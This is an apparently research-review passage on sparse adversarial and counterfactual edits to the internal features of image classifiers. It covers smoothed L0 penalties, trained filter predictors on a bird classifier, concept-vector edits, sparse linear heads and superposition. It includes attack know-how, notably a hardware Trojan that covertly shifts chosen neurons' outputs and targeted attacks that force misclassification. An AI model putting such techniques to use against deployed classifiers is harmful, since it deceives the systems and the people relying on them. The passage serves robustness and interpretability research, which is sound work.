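An L0 penalty is proportional to the number of altered channels, regardless of how large the changes are. The gradient of this count is zero wherever it exists, so it can't guide the optimisation. *σ-zero* (2024), a pixel attack, replaces the count with the sum of δₖ²/(δₖ² + σ). Each term is close to 1 when the change δₖ is large and close to 0 when it is tiny, and a smaller σ makes the transition sharper. The attack alternates between reaching a misclassification and reducing this approximate count.

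The two penalties can rank edits differently. When features may only increase, raising features 2 and 3 by 1 each has a lower L1 penalty than raising feature 2 alone by 3. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed count is instead lower for the single-channel edit, at about 1.00 compared with 1.98 for the two-channel edit. However, the smoothed count is not convex, and its slope is almost zero for large changes, so it does little to reverse a large, unnecessary change that the search has already made.

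Kanzow and Weiß avoid the approximation by pairing each variable with an auxiliary variable that may be positive only if the original variable is zero. They reward positive auxiliary variables by an amount chosen so that the new problem has the same minimum as the original. They then replace the requirement that at least one variable in each pair be zero with a penalty on the pair's product, and raise the penalty until the products are almost zero.

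The method was tested with untargeted attacks on 100 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Successful attacks altered about 11 pixels on average with one solver and about 29 with another solver for the same formulation. Plain hard thresholding, which sets small entries to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, altered about 17 pixels and was the fastest. The choice of solver evidently matters as much as the penalty, and the pixel count from any of these methods is only an upper limit on the smallest number that would suffice.

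Hard thresholding can also enforce a fixed count, by keeping only the k largest entries after each step. This avoids a problem with sweeping λ, which can skip some counts. Kanzow and Weiß note that every solution with an L0 penalty is also the best one for its own count, but that the best solution for a given count may not appear at any penalty weight.

Greedy selection picks one channel at a time by its gradient. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) applies it directly to the inner layers of image classifiers. The attacker hides a malicious circuit in the chip that runs the network. When a chosen image arrives, the circuit adds fixed amounts to a few neurons' outputs without changing the weights. To choose the neurons, the method computes how each output at the selected layer affects each class's score, then rates the neurons by how well a change would lower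 the current class's score and raise another's. The range of values at the layer limits each change.

Greedy selection is fast and works with any number of later layers, but it does not account for how channels combine. If features may only increase, it would start with feature 3, which has the largest gradient, and would then also need feature 2, although feature 2 alone would have been enough.

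### Success measured against sparsity

In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured how an L1 penalty affects the success of an attack that alters an inner representation, using tabular data rather than images. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a short code and reconstructs the row from it. The attack adds δ to the code, decodes the result and passes the decoded row to a separate classifier. For census records with 12 columns, the code has 16 numbers and the classifier predicts income level. The attack is untargeted, and they ran it on 500 records.

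| L1 weight | Success rate | Columns changed | L1 size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 4.66 | 4.45 |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 4.59 | 4.27 |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 4.53 | 3.53 |
| 1.0 | 29.0% | 4.55 | 2.55 |

The penalty reduced the attack's successes by more than two fifths and hardly reduced the number of changed columns. This result does not measure the effect of making δ sparse, because He et al. penalise and count changes in the decoded row. One entry of the code can affect many columns, so no soft threshold on the code can set a chosen column's change to zero.

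The number of changed columns may also have a minimum of about four. Four of the 12 columns are numerical, and the decoder reconstructs them by regression, so they probably differ slightly from the originals even when δ is zero. If any difference counts as a change, the count of 4.66 could have fallen by only about 0.66. He and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder keeps changes sparse by itself, but a minimum near four would produce the same figures.

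Their other attempts at sparsity did no better. A smoothed L0 penalty still changed 4.65 to 4.88 columns on average, with success between 51% and 55%. The penalty is almost flat for changes above about 0.3, which may be why it removed so few. They also tried undoing changes one at a time after a successful attack, but across six datasets and three types of classifier, this reduced the number of changed columns for only one combination of dataset and classifier type.

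The pixel results of Chen and colleagues seem to show the opposite. On 1,000 handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, success stayed at 100% as the L1 weight rose from 0 to 0.01, but the average L2 size grew from 1.95 to 2.40 and the largest single change from 0.51 to 0.85 of the brightness range. On small colour photographs, success was at least 99.9%, while the L1 size fell from 13.39 to 8.11 and the largest change rose from 0.045 to 0.209. These figures measure the size of the changes, not the number of altered pixels, but a smaller total with a larger maximum suggests that fewer pixels were altered.

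The search over the loss weight probably explains much of the contrast. Chen and colleagues adjusted the weight for each image until the attack succeeded, whereas He and colleagues kept it at 1 for every record, so a stronger penalty could stop the attack before it reached the boundary. When He and colleagues raised the weight from 0.5 to 1 in a separate test without an L1 penalty, success rose from 52% to 67%. A falling curve at a fixed weight therefore reflects the balance between the two terms at least as much as the number of changes the attack needs.

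*Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (2024) fixes how many pixels may change and computes a single change for a whole set of digit images. Its curves show that as the number of pixels grows, accuracy falls and the classifier assigns more images to the target digit. No equivalent curve seems to have been published for the pooled features of an image classifier, apart from the sparsity figures for networks trained to choose which filters to change.

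The closest comparison on an inner representation of images comes from Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*. They also used a variational autoencoder, which encoded photographs of faces as 200 numbers. They learned one δ that turns "smile" into "no smile" or the reverse for almost any face, and compared an L1 penalty with an L2 penalty. A classifier's average confidence in the new label for the decoded pictures was between 0.91 and 0.98 with L1, and between 0.95 and 0.98 with L2. The L1 changes were visibly sparser, and Creswell and colleagues found no clear effect on the overall quality of the attack. They tested each penalty at only one setting, which is not enough to tell how much sparser the change could be before it weakened the attack. The change also had to work for a whole class of faces, which is harder than fooling the classifier on one.

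Clements and Lao provide the most direct evidence that changing very few intermediate values can be enough to change a classifier's output. In seven-layer networks that classify handwritten digits, they altered an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer to make the network assign a selected image to a specified class. That is about one neuron in 3,300, so the result does not translate directly to a layer of a few hundred pooled features.

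Measuring the missing curve for a linear head would take little compute, but the size of each change would have to be limited. Without a limit, if a target class gives some channel more weight than every other class does, the attacker can raise that channel alone until the target class has the highest score. The success rate for one altered channel would then only measure how many classes have such a channel.

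## Training a network to predict which filters to change

A penalised search must start again for every image. The alternative is to train a second network that takes an image's pooled features and outputs the change in one pass. Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, trained such a network for a bird species classifier. Their method is the closest published match to a targeted sparse attack on pooled features, although they present its output as an explanation of the classifier's decision. The method first appeared in a journal in 2022, and two later studies build on it.

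The classifier is VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer has 512 filters. Tariq and colleagues replaced its dense layers with global average pooling, dropout (which zeroes random features during training only) and one softmax output layer. They started from weights learned on ImageNet and trained the network on Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which contains photographs of 200 species. The network reached 99.0% accuracy on the training images but 69.5% on the 5,794 test images. Because the head is a single linear layer, a linear programme could find the smallest change exactly.

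The second network reuses the classifier's convolutional layers, with their weights frozen, and adds one trainable dense layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. One version of the network finds filters that are enough to keep a prediction, and the other finds filters whose increased activation would change it.

### Minimum correct filters

The "minimum correct" filters of an image are the smallest set that preserves the prediction when all other filters are set to zero. The method predicts them by passing the dense layer's outputs through a sigmoid, which maps each value to between 0 and 1, and then setting values below 0.5 to zero. Training pushes the remaining values towards 1, and at test time the method rounds them to 1. The method multiplies the pooled features by the resulting mask before they enter the head.

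The training loss has three terms:

- cross-entropy between the head's output on the masked features and the chosen class
- an L1 penalty on the mask, with weight λ = 2
- a "logits loss", which rewards keeping filters that contribute strongly to the class's logit

The printed formula for the last term has two minus signs, which would penalise strong contributions. The accompanying text and the reported values are consistent with rewarding them instead.

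In the main example, the classifier identifies a red-winged blackbird with 99.9% confidence. When the mask keeps only 13 of the 512 filters, the confidence is still 99.8%. Of the three most active filters, 295 and 399 respond around the red patch on the wing, and 5 responds to the belly.

Tariq and colleagues also varied λ, but not on blackbirds alone. They trained the mask to make the classifier assign every image in the dataset to "Red-winged blackbird", and these are the results on the test images:

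| λ | Assigned to "Red-winged blackbird" | Cross-entropy | Filters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.341 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.568 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 98.1% | 0.973 | 11.4 |

Only 30 of the 5,794 test images show that species, so the table reports a targeted attack that works by zeroing filters. The attack is far from sparse, because a mask that keeps 16 filters zeroes up to 496 others, and the change δ has a non-zero entry for each of those that was active. Without the logits loss, at λ = 2, the mask kept 14.9 filters and succeeded on 99.2% of the images, but the cross-entropy rose to 0.678, so the predictions were less confident.

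These λ values are on a different scale from those for the per-image search. With 21.9 filters kept at mask values of at least 0.5, the penalty as printed would exceed 10, but the reported value is 0.618. Dividing the penalty by the batch size of 32 would explain the difference and make the effective penalty about a thirtieth of the stated one.

### Minimum incorrect filters

The "minimum incorrect" filters are those that would have changed the prediction to a chosen class if they had been more active. Here the predictor computes

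δ = ReLU(Wg + b),

where g is the vector of pooled features, and W and b are the dense layer's weights and constants. The head then classifies g + δ. The loss is the cross-entropy for the target class plus an L1 penalty on δ with weight λ = 1, and there is no logits loss. Tariq and colleagues trained both versions for 200 passes over the training images.

Because of the ReLU, δ can only increase filter activations, so the method solves the increase-only version of the problem and cannot lower activations that support the current class.

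For the same blackbird photograph, Tariq and colleagues chose "Bronzed cowbird", the classifier's third-ranked class, as the target. The predicted additions made the head output that class with 99.9% confidence. Of the three filters shown, filter 15 responds most to the cowbird's red eye, filter 158 to a bluish tinge on its wing and filter 297 to its black neck. Both species have a black neck, so the predicted set can include filters that don't distinguish the two birds.

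This addition was almost certainly larger than necessary, because a predictor trained on cross-entropy overshoots just as a per-image search does. At a probability of 99.9%, the cowbird's logit is at least 6.9 higher than any other species' logit.

In a second example, the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a myrtle warbler with 92% confidence. The most active of the minimum correct filters, number 504, responded mostly to branches in the background. Raising the activations of 13 filters changed the prediction to the correct species with 91% confidence.

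These two cases are the main evidence that the additive version works. Tariq and colleagues do not report its success rate over the test set or the average number of filters it raises. The percentages and filter counts in the table above are all for the masks, so they do not measure the success of sparse additions.

### One predictor or one search per image

*Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023), a survey of explanation methods, calls this approach amortised, meaning that a single trained explainer produces each explanation in one forward pass, with no separate fitting for each image. The survey also says that it is difficult to balance the quality of the explanations against their speed.

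For this classifier, using a predictor probably saves little computation compared with searching separately for each image. Both approaches have to run the image through VGG-16's convolutional layers. The predictor then multiplies once by a 512×512 matrix, while the per-image search solves a linear programme with 512 variables and 199 inequalities. The predictor also has to be trained separately for each target class, so covering all 200 species would take 200 dense layers with about 52 million weights in total. A predictor is more useful when several layers follow the features being changed, because each step of a per-image search then has to pass through all of them.

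The predictor offers no guarantee for an individual image. Its weights minimise the average loss over the training set, so the change it predicts for a particular image may be too large, or may fail. For example, in the three-class head from the earlier sections, an image with features (2, 1, 0, 1) needs an increase-only change with an L1 size of at least 2 to bring B level with both rivals. For a second image with features (3, 1, 0, 1), the smallest such change is (0, 2.33, 1.33, 0), which has an L1 size of 3.67. A predictor that always output this larger change would succeed on both images (up to a tie), but the change would be almost twice as large as necessary on the first.

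Nothing in the loss except the penalty discourages such a fixed output. With a linear head, adding the same δ to every image's features shifts the logits by the same amounts, so a large enough δ can make the classifier label every image as a cowbird. The changed filters would then describe the target class but reveal nothing about why the classifier had rejected that class for a particular photograph. Tariq and colleagues do not report how much the raised filters vary between images, which would show whether this happens, or compare the predicted changes with the exact minimum. A compromise that needs little computation would be to use the predictor's output to choose the filters and then solve a small linear programme for the amounts.

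### Making the change visible

Most people learn little from a list of filter numbers, so Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, added a decoder, a network that turns features back into a picture. They first trained it to reconstruct ordinary images from the classifier's last convolutional layer, keeping the classifier frozen and using the average absolute pixel error as the loss. They then gave it features edited by the earlier method. When the edit raised the outputs of the filters that turn a "7" into a "9", the decoder produced an image of a 9.

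Khan and colleagues tested FCVE on handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothes. When they edited an image of a T-shirt towards "pullover", it gained long sleeves and lost its printed pattern. They infer that the classifier relies more on shape than on pattern, but this inference is shaky because a decoder can lose fine detail even without an edit.

FCVE produced the most realistic images of the five methods compared, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. It scored 0.50 on digits and 2.02 on clothes, while the best of the other four methods scored 22.83 and 62.31. But its images also differed most from the originals. Their average pixel difference was 0.098 on digits and 0.198 on clothes, compared with 0.016 and 0.013 for the closest method. Evidently, a small change in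 the features does not always produce a small change in the decoded picture.

The realism of the decoded pictures may come more from the decoder than from the edit. A decoder trained only to draw digits will tend to draw a digit, even from features that no digit produces. Khan and colleagues do not report the obvious check of feeding the decoded picture back into the classifier to see whether it is assigned to the target class. They cite the earlier results on birds as evidence that the edits are faithful to the classifier, but those results come from switching off minimum correct filters, whereas the change from 7 to 9 comes from raising minimum incorrect ones.

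### Retraining with the identified filters

In *Leveraging counterfactual concepts for debugging and improving CNN model performance*, Tariq and Zia (2025) used only the minimum correct filters to repair the bird classifier, although the title mentions counterfactual concepts. For each species, they pooled the filters found on training images that the classifier had identified correctly with more than 90% confidence. They then retrained the classifier with two extra loss terms, one rewarding activity in the filters of the correct species and the other penalising activity in all other filters.

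Test accuracy rose from 69.48% to 70.64%. However, retraining without the extra terms gave 70.2%, so the filters account for at most 0.44 percentage points, or about 25 test images. The 70.64% is the best result from eight weightings of the two terms, three of which did no better than plain retraining. No repeated runs are reported, so a difference of this size could be chance. Recall, the share of a species' images that the classifier names correctly, changed much more for individual species. It rose from 30% to 70% for the boat-tailed grackle and fell from 50% to 30% for the American crow.

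The same filters can flag a prediction as a likely error when the test image's minimum correct filters overlap too little with the pooled set for the predicted species. One version of this rule caught 541 of the 1,769 errors and wrongly flagged 256 correct predictions. Another caught 680 and wrongly flagged 370. Both versions missed most errors, which Tariq and Zia attribute to overfitting, since the classifier is almost perfect on the training images and the filters collected from them match the test images less well.

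### Does the change explain the decision or only fool the classifier?

A counterfactual explanation and a minimal adversarial perturbation solve the same formal problem. They can differ in whether the changed example could occur in reality and whether a person would recognise the change as relevant.

The best evidence for Tariq and colleagues' method comes from edits to the photographs, which showed that the visible features suggested by the filters do affect the classifier. After the method had identified the cowbird's eye and wing, they painted these onto the blackbird. Changing the eye colour alone did not alter the prediction. Adding a bluish patch to the wing gave "Bronzed cowbird" at 53%, and both edits together gave 82%. In the misclassified photograph, replacing the bird's orange wing patch with a red one produced the correct species at 96%.

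However, these are only two photographs, and neither has a control. A bluish patch painted elsewhere on the bird, or a patch of another colour on the wing, might also have lowered the blackbird's score. Tariq and colleagues also don't report whether filters 15 and 158 became more active after the painting, as they should have if their explanation is correct.

They offer broader evidence for the minimum correct filters. For five species, they collected the filters that the masks kept across the species' test images and switched them all off:

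| Species | Recall before | Recall, these filters off | Recall, random filters off | Overall accuracy, these filters off | Filters off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 31 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 67.4% | 43 |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 33 |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 44 |
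| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 37 |

The filters matter to their species, since recall collapses while overall accuracy falls by no more than 3.5 points from 69.5%. But this is a weak test of the method. Training rewarded the masks for keeping filters that add to the species' logit, and with a linear head, removing such filters must lower that logit. Random filters are also easier to beat than the filters with the largest product of activity and weight, which can be computed without training a second network. The pattern is also common in image classifiers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing even a single unit tends to barely change overall accuracy but significantly hurts a few classes.

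The results for the whole test set are evidence against treating the minimum correct filters as the reason for a decision. If about 16 filters are enough to make 99.1% of the images be classified as red-winged blackbirds, then finding such a set for a real blackbird does not show that the classifier relied on it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) makes the same objection to methods that prune a network to the fewest neurons that preserve its output. Those methods often selected neurons that were inactive on the original image and became active only after pruning. A mask on pooled features cannot activate an inactive filter, because multiplying zero by the mask still gives zero, but it can still keep filters that mattered little when all the others were active.

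*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a related failure in trained explainers. When the network that selects features is trained jointly with the network that predicts from them, the selection itself can encode the answer. Tariq and colleagues avoid joint training by freezing the classifier, but their mask can still encode the answer, as it must when it changes the classifier's prediction for a photograph of a sparrow to "blackbird".

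An edit that raises recognisable cowbird filters may still be no more meaningful than an attack, because ordinary pixel attacks also raise recognisable filters. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes an invisible change to the pixels that made a classifier mistake a ski resort for a bedroom. The change weakened the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened those for beds, heads and sofas where the picture contained none. Across many images and classes, attacks most changed the few units that mattered most to a class.

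A more useful test compares the result with real members of the target class. In *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020) collected 100 failed counterfactuals, which were altered digits that a classifier labelled "0" although the alterations made no sense as explanations. Compared with 100 real training images labelled "0", the failures generally had higher logits for the other nine digits. Jung and colleagues attribute the failures to the objective, which only raised the target class's score. When they instead pulled all the logits towards their averages over real images of that class, the altered digits became recognisable. Without this term, the results again looked like adversarial examples. The method alters pixels, not intermediate features. Jung and colleagues also did not plot the logits of successful counterfactuals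 from the older method, so the link between odd logits and failure is plausible but not fully established.

The additive method has the kind of objective that Jung and colleagues criticise, and it can only increase filter activations. The filters that responded to the blackbird's red patch stay as active as before, and the blackbird's logit falls only if some raised filter has a negative weight for that species. The edited features may well describe a bird with the marks of both species, which no photograph of a cowbird would produce. Tariq and colleagues do not report a comparison between the logits of edited features and those of real cowbirds, though it would take very little work. Even a perfect match would not show that the edited features resemble those of real cowbirds, because the 512 features can move in at least 312 independent directions without changing any of the 200 logits.

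*On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* constrains the features themselves. Its method, PIECE, finds features of the image that would be exceptional in the target class and changes them to values that are normal there. For the blackbird, that would presumably mean lowering the filters for the red patch as well as raising those for the eye and the wing. This would probably change more filters than the sparsest edit that works, since PIECE changes every exceptional feature, including those that don't need to change for the classifier to predict the target class.

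Tariq and colleagues also showed thirty non-experts and ten experts the classifier's decisions on ten images and asked them to rate the explanations for understandability, usefulness and confidence. Both groups rated the filter-based explanations highest. Experts gave them 4.2 to 4.5, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights image regions. (The stated scale runs only from 0 to 4, so its description must be wrong.) The ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misrepresents the classifier. A more informative test would be whether people who had seen the filters could predict the classifier's answers on new photographs.

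## Changing concepts instead of single channels

An edit to 13 of 512 filters is sparse only when counted in filters. The pooled features form a single vector, and other coordinates describe it just as well. For example, the coordinates could measure how much of each visual concept, such as stripes or snow, the vector contains. Each concept is then a direction in feature space, and moving along that direction usually changes every channel a little.

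### The same edit in two sets of coordinates

Suppose a network has two pooled features. Moving them in the direction (0.6, 0.8) adds stripes, and moving them in the direction (0.8, −0.6) adds spots. The head predicts "horse" with a margin of 5 over "zebra", and zebra's weights minus horse's weights are d = (3, 4). Either of these edits brings the two classes level:

| Edit | Change to the channels | Stripes and spots added | L1 size in channels | L1 size in concepts |
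|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise channel 2 | (0, 1.25) | (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Add stripes | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 1.4 | 1 |

An L1 penalty on the channels selects raising channel 2, because this changes only one channel, even though it both adds stripes and removes spots. An L1 penalty on the concepts instead selects adding stripes alone, which changes both channels. Removing spots doesn't help the attack, because moving along the spots direction leaves the margin unchanged. Raising channel 2 removes them only because neither channel responds to stripes alone.

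An edit built from concept vectors c₁, c₂, … has the form δ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, and concept i closes the gap at the rate d·cᵢ. For a linear head, the linear programme for single channels still works if these rates replace the entries of d. The argument that K − 1 altered entries are enough for K classes also still holds, provided some combination of the concepts can produce the target class. Such a combination may not exist when there are fewer concepts than channels.

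### Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations

Researchers usually find a concept's direction by training a small classifier on the features. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes how an experimenter collects images with and without the concept, computes their features at some layer, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to that boundary. The review also describes a study that gives a reason to prefer concepts to pixels. Fifty people were asked whether a network relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. Given maps of important pixels, 52% answered correctly, while people given concept scores almost always did.

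Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use such vectors to explain errors, for example why a classifier took a zebra for an African hunting dog. They collected 100 images with and 100 without each of 170 concepts, which include objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They kept the 168 concepts that a linear classifier could recognise with at least 70% accuracy from the features just before the last layer of a ResNet-18. The method then searches for the weights w that minimise

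L(h(φ(x) + w₁c̃₁ + w₂c̃₂ + …), y) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂,

where L is cross-entropy, y is the correct label, α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. The two penalties form an elastic net on the concept weights. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help to correct the mistake, and a large negative weight means that removing it would.

Each c̃ᵢ is the concept's unit vector multiplied by Dᵢ. Dᵢ is the distance from the boundary to the farthest image on the concept's side, among the images used to learn the concept. A weight of 1 for redness therefore adds as much redness as the reddest of those images had. This puts the concepts on a comparable scale, unlike raw channels.

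The search also bounds each weight. If the image already lies on the concept's side of the boundary, the weight cannot be positive, so the method never explains an error by adding water to a picture that contains water. If the concept is absent, the weight cannot be negative, and it can rise only until the concept is as strong as in the strongest example. For an image at distance −2 from the boundary and Dᵢ = 4, that limit is 1.5. (The printed formula for the lower limit divides by a negative number and so comes out positive. Dividing by Dᵢ gives the intended result.)

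After each gradient step, the method moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. With the default settings, zero is one limit of every range, so this step can set weights to exactly zero and the search needs no soft threshold.

These bounds do not guarantee realistic features. The method computes each bound as if the other concepts stayed fixed, but concept vectors overlap, so adding a bed may also move the features towards "pillow". The pooled features can also become negative.

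### Tests on planted correlations

To test the method against a known answer, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to distinguish five animals, using deliberately biased data. In each classifier's training data, one animal appeared only with a particular concept, such as dogs only in snow. They retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18, on 750 images, so the head in these tests is linear. They then took 50 misclassified images of that animal without the concept and checked whether the method ranked the concept among its top three.

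It was in 95% of cases on average. Ranking each concept by how much adding it alone raised the correct class's probability reached 91%, an earlier method called CoCoX reached 73%, and random choice reached 2%. Five of the 20 scenarios show how much the results vary:

| Animal and planted concept | Accuracy with / without the concept | Found by the full method | Found one concept at a time | Found in an unbiased classifier |
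|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, snow | 76% / 12% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Dog, chair | 74% / 54% | 98% | 36% | 0% |
| Elephant, building | 82% / 72% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Dog, grass | 96% / 56% | 70% | 78% | 0% |
| Bird, water | 78% / 42% | 96% | 100% | 66% |

The joint search beat the simpler ranking in six scenarios, did worse in seven and tied in seven. Dogs with chairs account for about four fifths of its average advantage. The last column, from a classifier trained without planted correlations, is zero in 17 scenarios. This is good evidence that the method detects the bias and not just concepts that often appear with the animal, although birds and water are an exception.

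The 95% measures how often the edit identifies the right concept. Abid and colleagues do not report how often the edited features changed the prediction. Their desired label y is the correct one, but the optimisation does not require this. Replacing y with any wrong class t would turn the method into a targeted attack that changes a sparse set of concepts. The results would probably be worse, because the correct class is likely to be closer to the model's original prediction than a class drawn at random.

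The method can only identify concepts on its list. When Abid and colleagues removed snow from the list, the highest-ranked concepts for the snow-biased dog classifier were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. In a test on skin diseases, the method sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan", presumably because those vectors resemble some relevant skin texture. Yeh and colleagues describe a score for such gaps. The score is the best accuracy above chance that any predictor can reach from the concept scores alone, divided by the classifier's own accuracy above chance. A low score means that the classifier relies on something missing from the list, so an attack restricted to the list could miss a much smaller edit.

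### Fewer channels per class

Another approach keeps the channels as coordinates but changes the head so that each class depends on only a few channels. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, did this for ResNet-50, which has 2,048 pooled features. They left the convolutional layers unchanged, fitted a series of new linear layers with an elastic-net penalty on the weights, and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

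For ImageNet, about 20 to 30 features per class were enough. The table also shows accuracy with each class limited to its ten largest weights. Places-10 contains ten kinds of scene, such as bridges and volcanoes.

| Classifier | Original head | Sparse head | Original, ten largest weights | Sparse, ten largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2% | 60.0% | 29.0% | 45.8% |
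| Places-10 | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

When each class uses 20 channels, at most 40 channels can affect the margin between two given classes, and each channel is used by only about ten of the 1,000 classes on average. An attacker therefore has fewer channels to choose from, but increasing one of them also raises the scores of fewer competing classes.

The most relevant result for sparse attacks is Wong and colleagues' finding that setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse head's errors on ImageNet. Each correction is a one-channel edit that produces a specified class. An attacker who could also choose the size of the change would do at least as well on these images. But the images were already misclassified, so many may have been close to the decision boundary. The rate also applies to the refitted head, and the fitting procedure standardises the features,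 so "zero" may mean a channel's average value rather than no activity.

People could often see why the feature had been active. For about 71% of the misclassified images, paid annotators judged that the pattern detected by the predicted class's top feature was present, compared with 17% for a random feature. In another test, annotators saw five features of an unnamed class and had to pick the image that the classifier scored highest for it. They picked correctly 63% of the time with a sparse head and 36% with the original head, where guessing would give 33%. (Those features came from an adversarially trained network, whose features are easier to visualise.)

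Wong and colleagues then used the patterns to change predictions. They showed annotators the images that most activated a given feature and asked what the images had in common and whether that pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. One pattern was a chain-link fence, which counted as evidence for "ballplayer", and another was water, which counted as evidence for "snorkel". Adding the fence or the water to photographs of other things made the sparse classifier predict those classes, and sometimes fooled the original head too. They describe the effect as consistent, but for images they give only examples, not a success rate. For a text classifier, replacing a positive word with a negative word linked to the same feature reversed the predicted sentiment 73% of the time with a sparse head and 52% with the original.

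### When concepts outnumber dimensions

A list of concepts can be longer than the list of channels. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more concepts in a layer than the layer has dimensions. (They usually call these concepts "features", which are different from pooled features.) A layer with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the concept directions must overlap. If concept i has strength aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, then measuring concept j gives

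aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other concepts i.

The second part is interference, which stays small on ordinary images because most concepts are absent from any one image. An attacker can increase it by combining concepts that never occur together.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies interference in the head, where each class's weight vector is used as a concept direction. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from 512 pooled features, so the class vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Moving the features along w_t − w_s, from the current class s towards the target t, changes the logit of any other class j in proportion to wⱼ·(w_t − w_s). The same interference occurred in the three-class head above, where raising feature 3 to increase B's logit increased C's even more.

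The arrangement of the vectors matters as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues compare two models whose first two classes have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack from the first class to the second moves along (−1, 1). This leaves the third class's logit unchanged if that class's vector is (1, 1)/√2, but lowers it by √2 if the vector is (1, −1)/√2.

Superposition and vulnerability are strongly linked in small artificial models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that vulnerability rose with the number of concepts per dimension, but left open how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis trained models to compress 100 input values into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. More superposition generally made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

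Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial classification task in which each input carries evidence for several classes and the true class is the one with the most evidence. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction without changing the true class. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The directions of the attack's changes closely matched those predicted from the class vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

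The evidence from trained image classifiers is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a ResNet-18, so they tested only whether adversarial training reduces it. They measured superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active concepts) could reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction was better for adversarially trained networks. They could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but activations that occupy fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the number of concepts per dimension stayed the same.

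Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the head of several classifiers and attacked the classifiers by changing input pixels. For each successful attack, they correlated the change in each class's logit with the change expected from the class vectors, leaving out the original class and the class predicted after the attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average correlation for a vision transformer was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For a ResNet-50, which pools its features before the narrow layer, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

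Part of that correlation follows from the geometry. Both quantities are projections of the same class vectors, one onto the shift the attack caused and the other onto w_t − w_s. If the class vectors are spread evenly over all directions of a two-dimensional layer, an arbitrary shift that favours the target over the original class gives an average correlation of about 0.64.

More seriously, the wider layer did not make the transformer robust. With two dimensions, its accuracy was 57.6% on clean images and 11.5% under attack. With ten, it was 89.1% and 13.8%. If every image it classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without one, about 20% of its correct answers survived in the narrow version and 15% in the wide one. The result from the artificial task, where enough dimensions removed the attacks, therefore did not carry over. Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly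 unchanged accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Interference is mostly inefficient for an attacker who edits features directly. Adding one unit of the target concept raises that concept's measured strength by one, while adding one unit of an overlapping concept raises it only by the overlap between the two, which is less than one. An L1 penalty on concepts therefore favours changing the target concept directly. Interference helps more when the attacker can change each concept only slightly or has to avoid changing the target concept.

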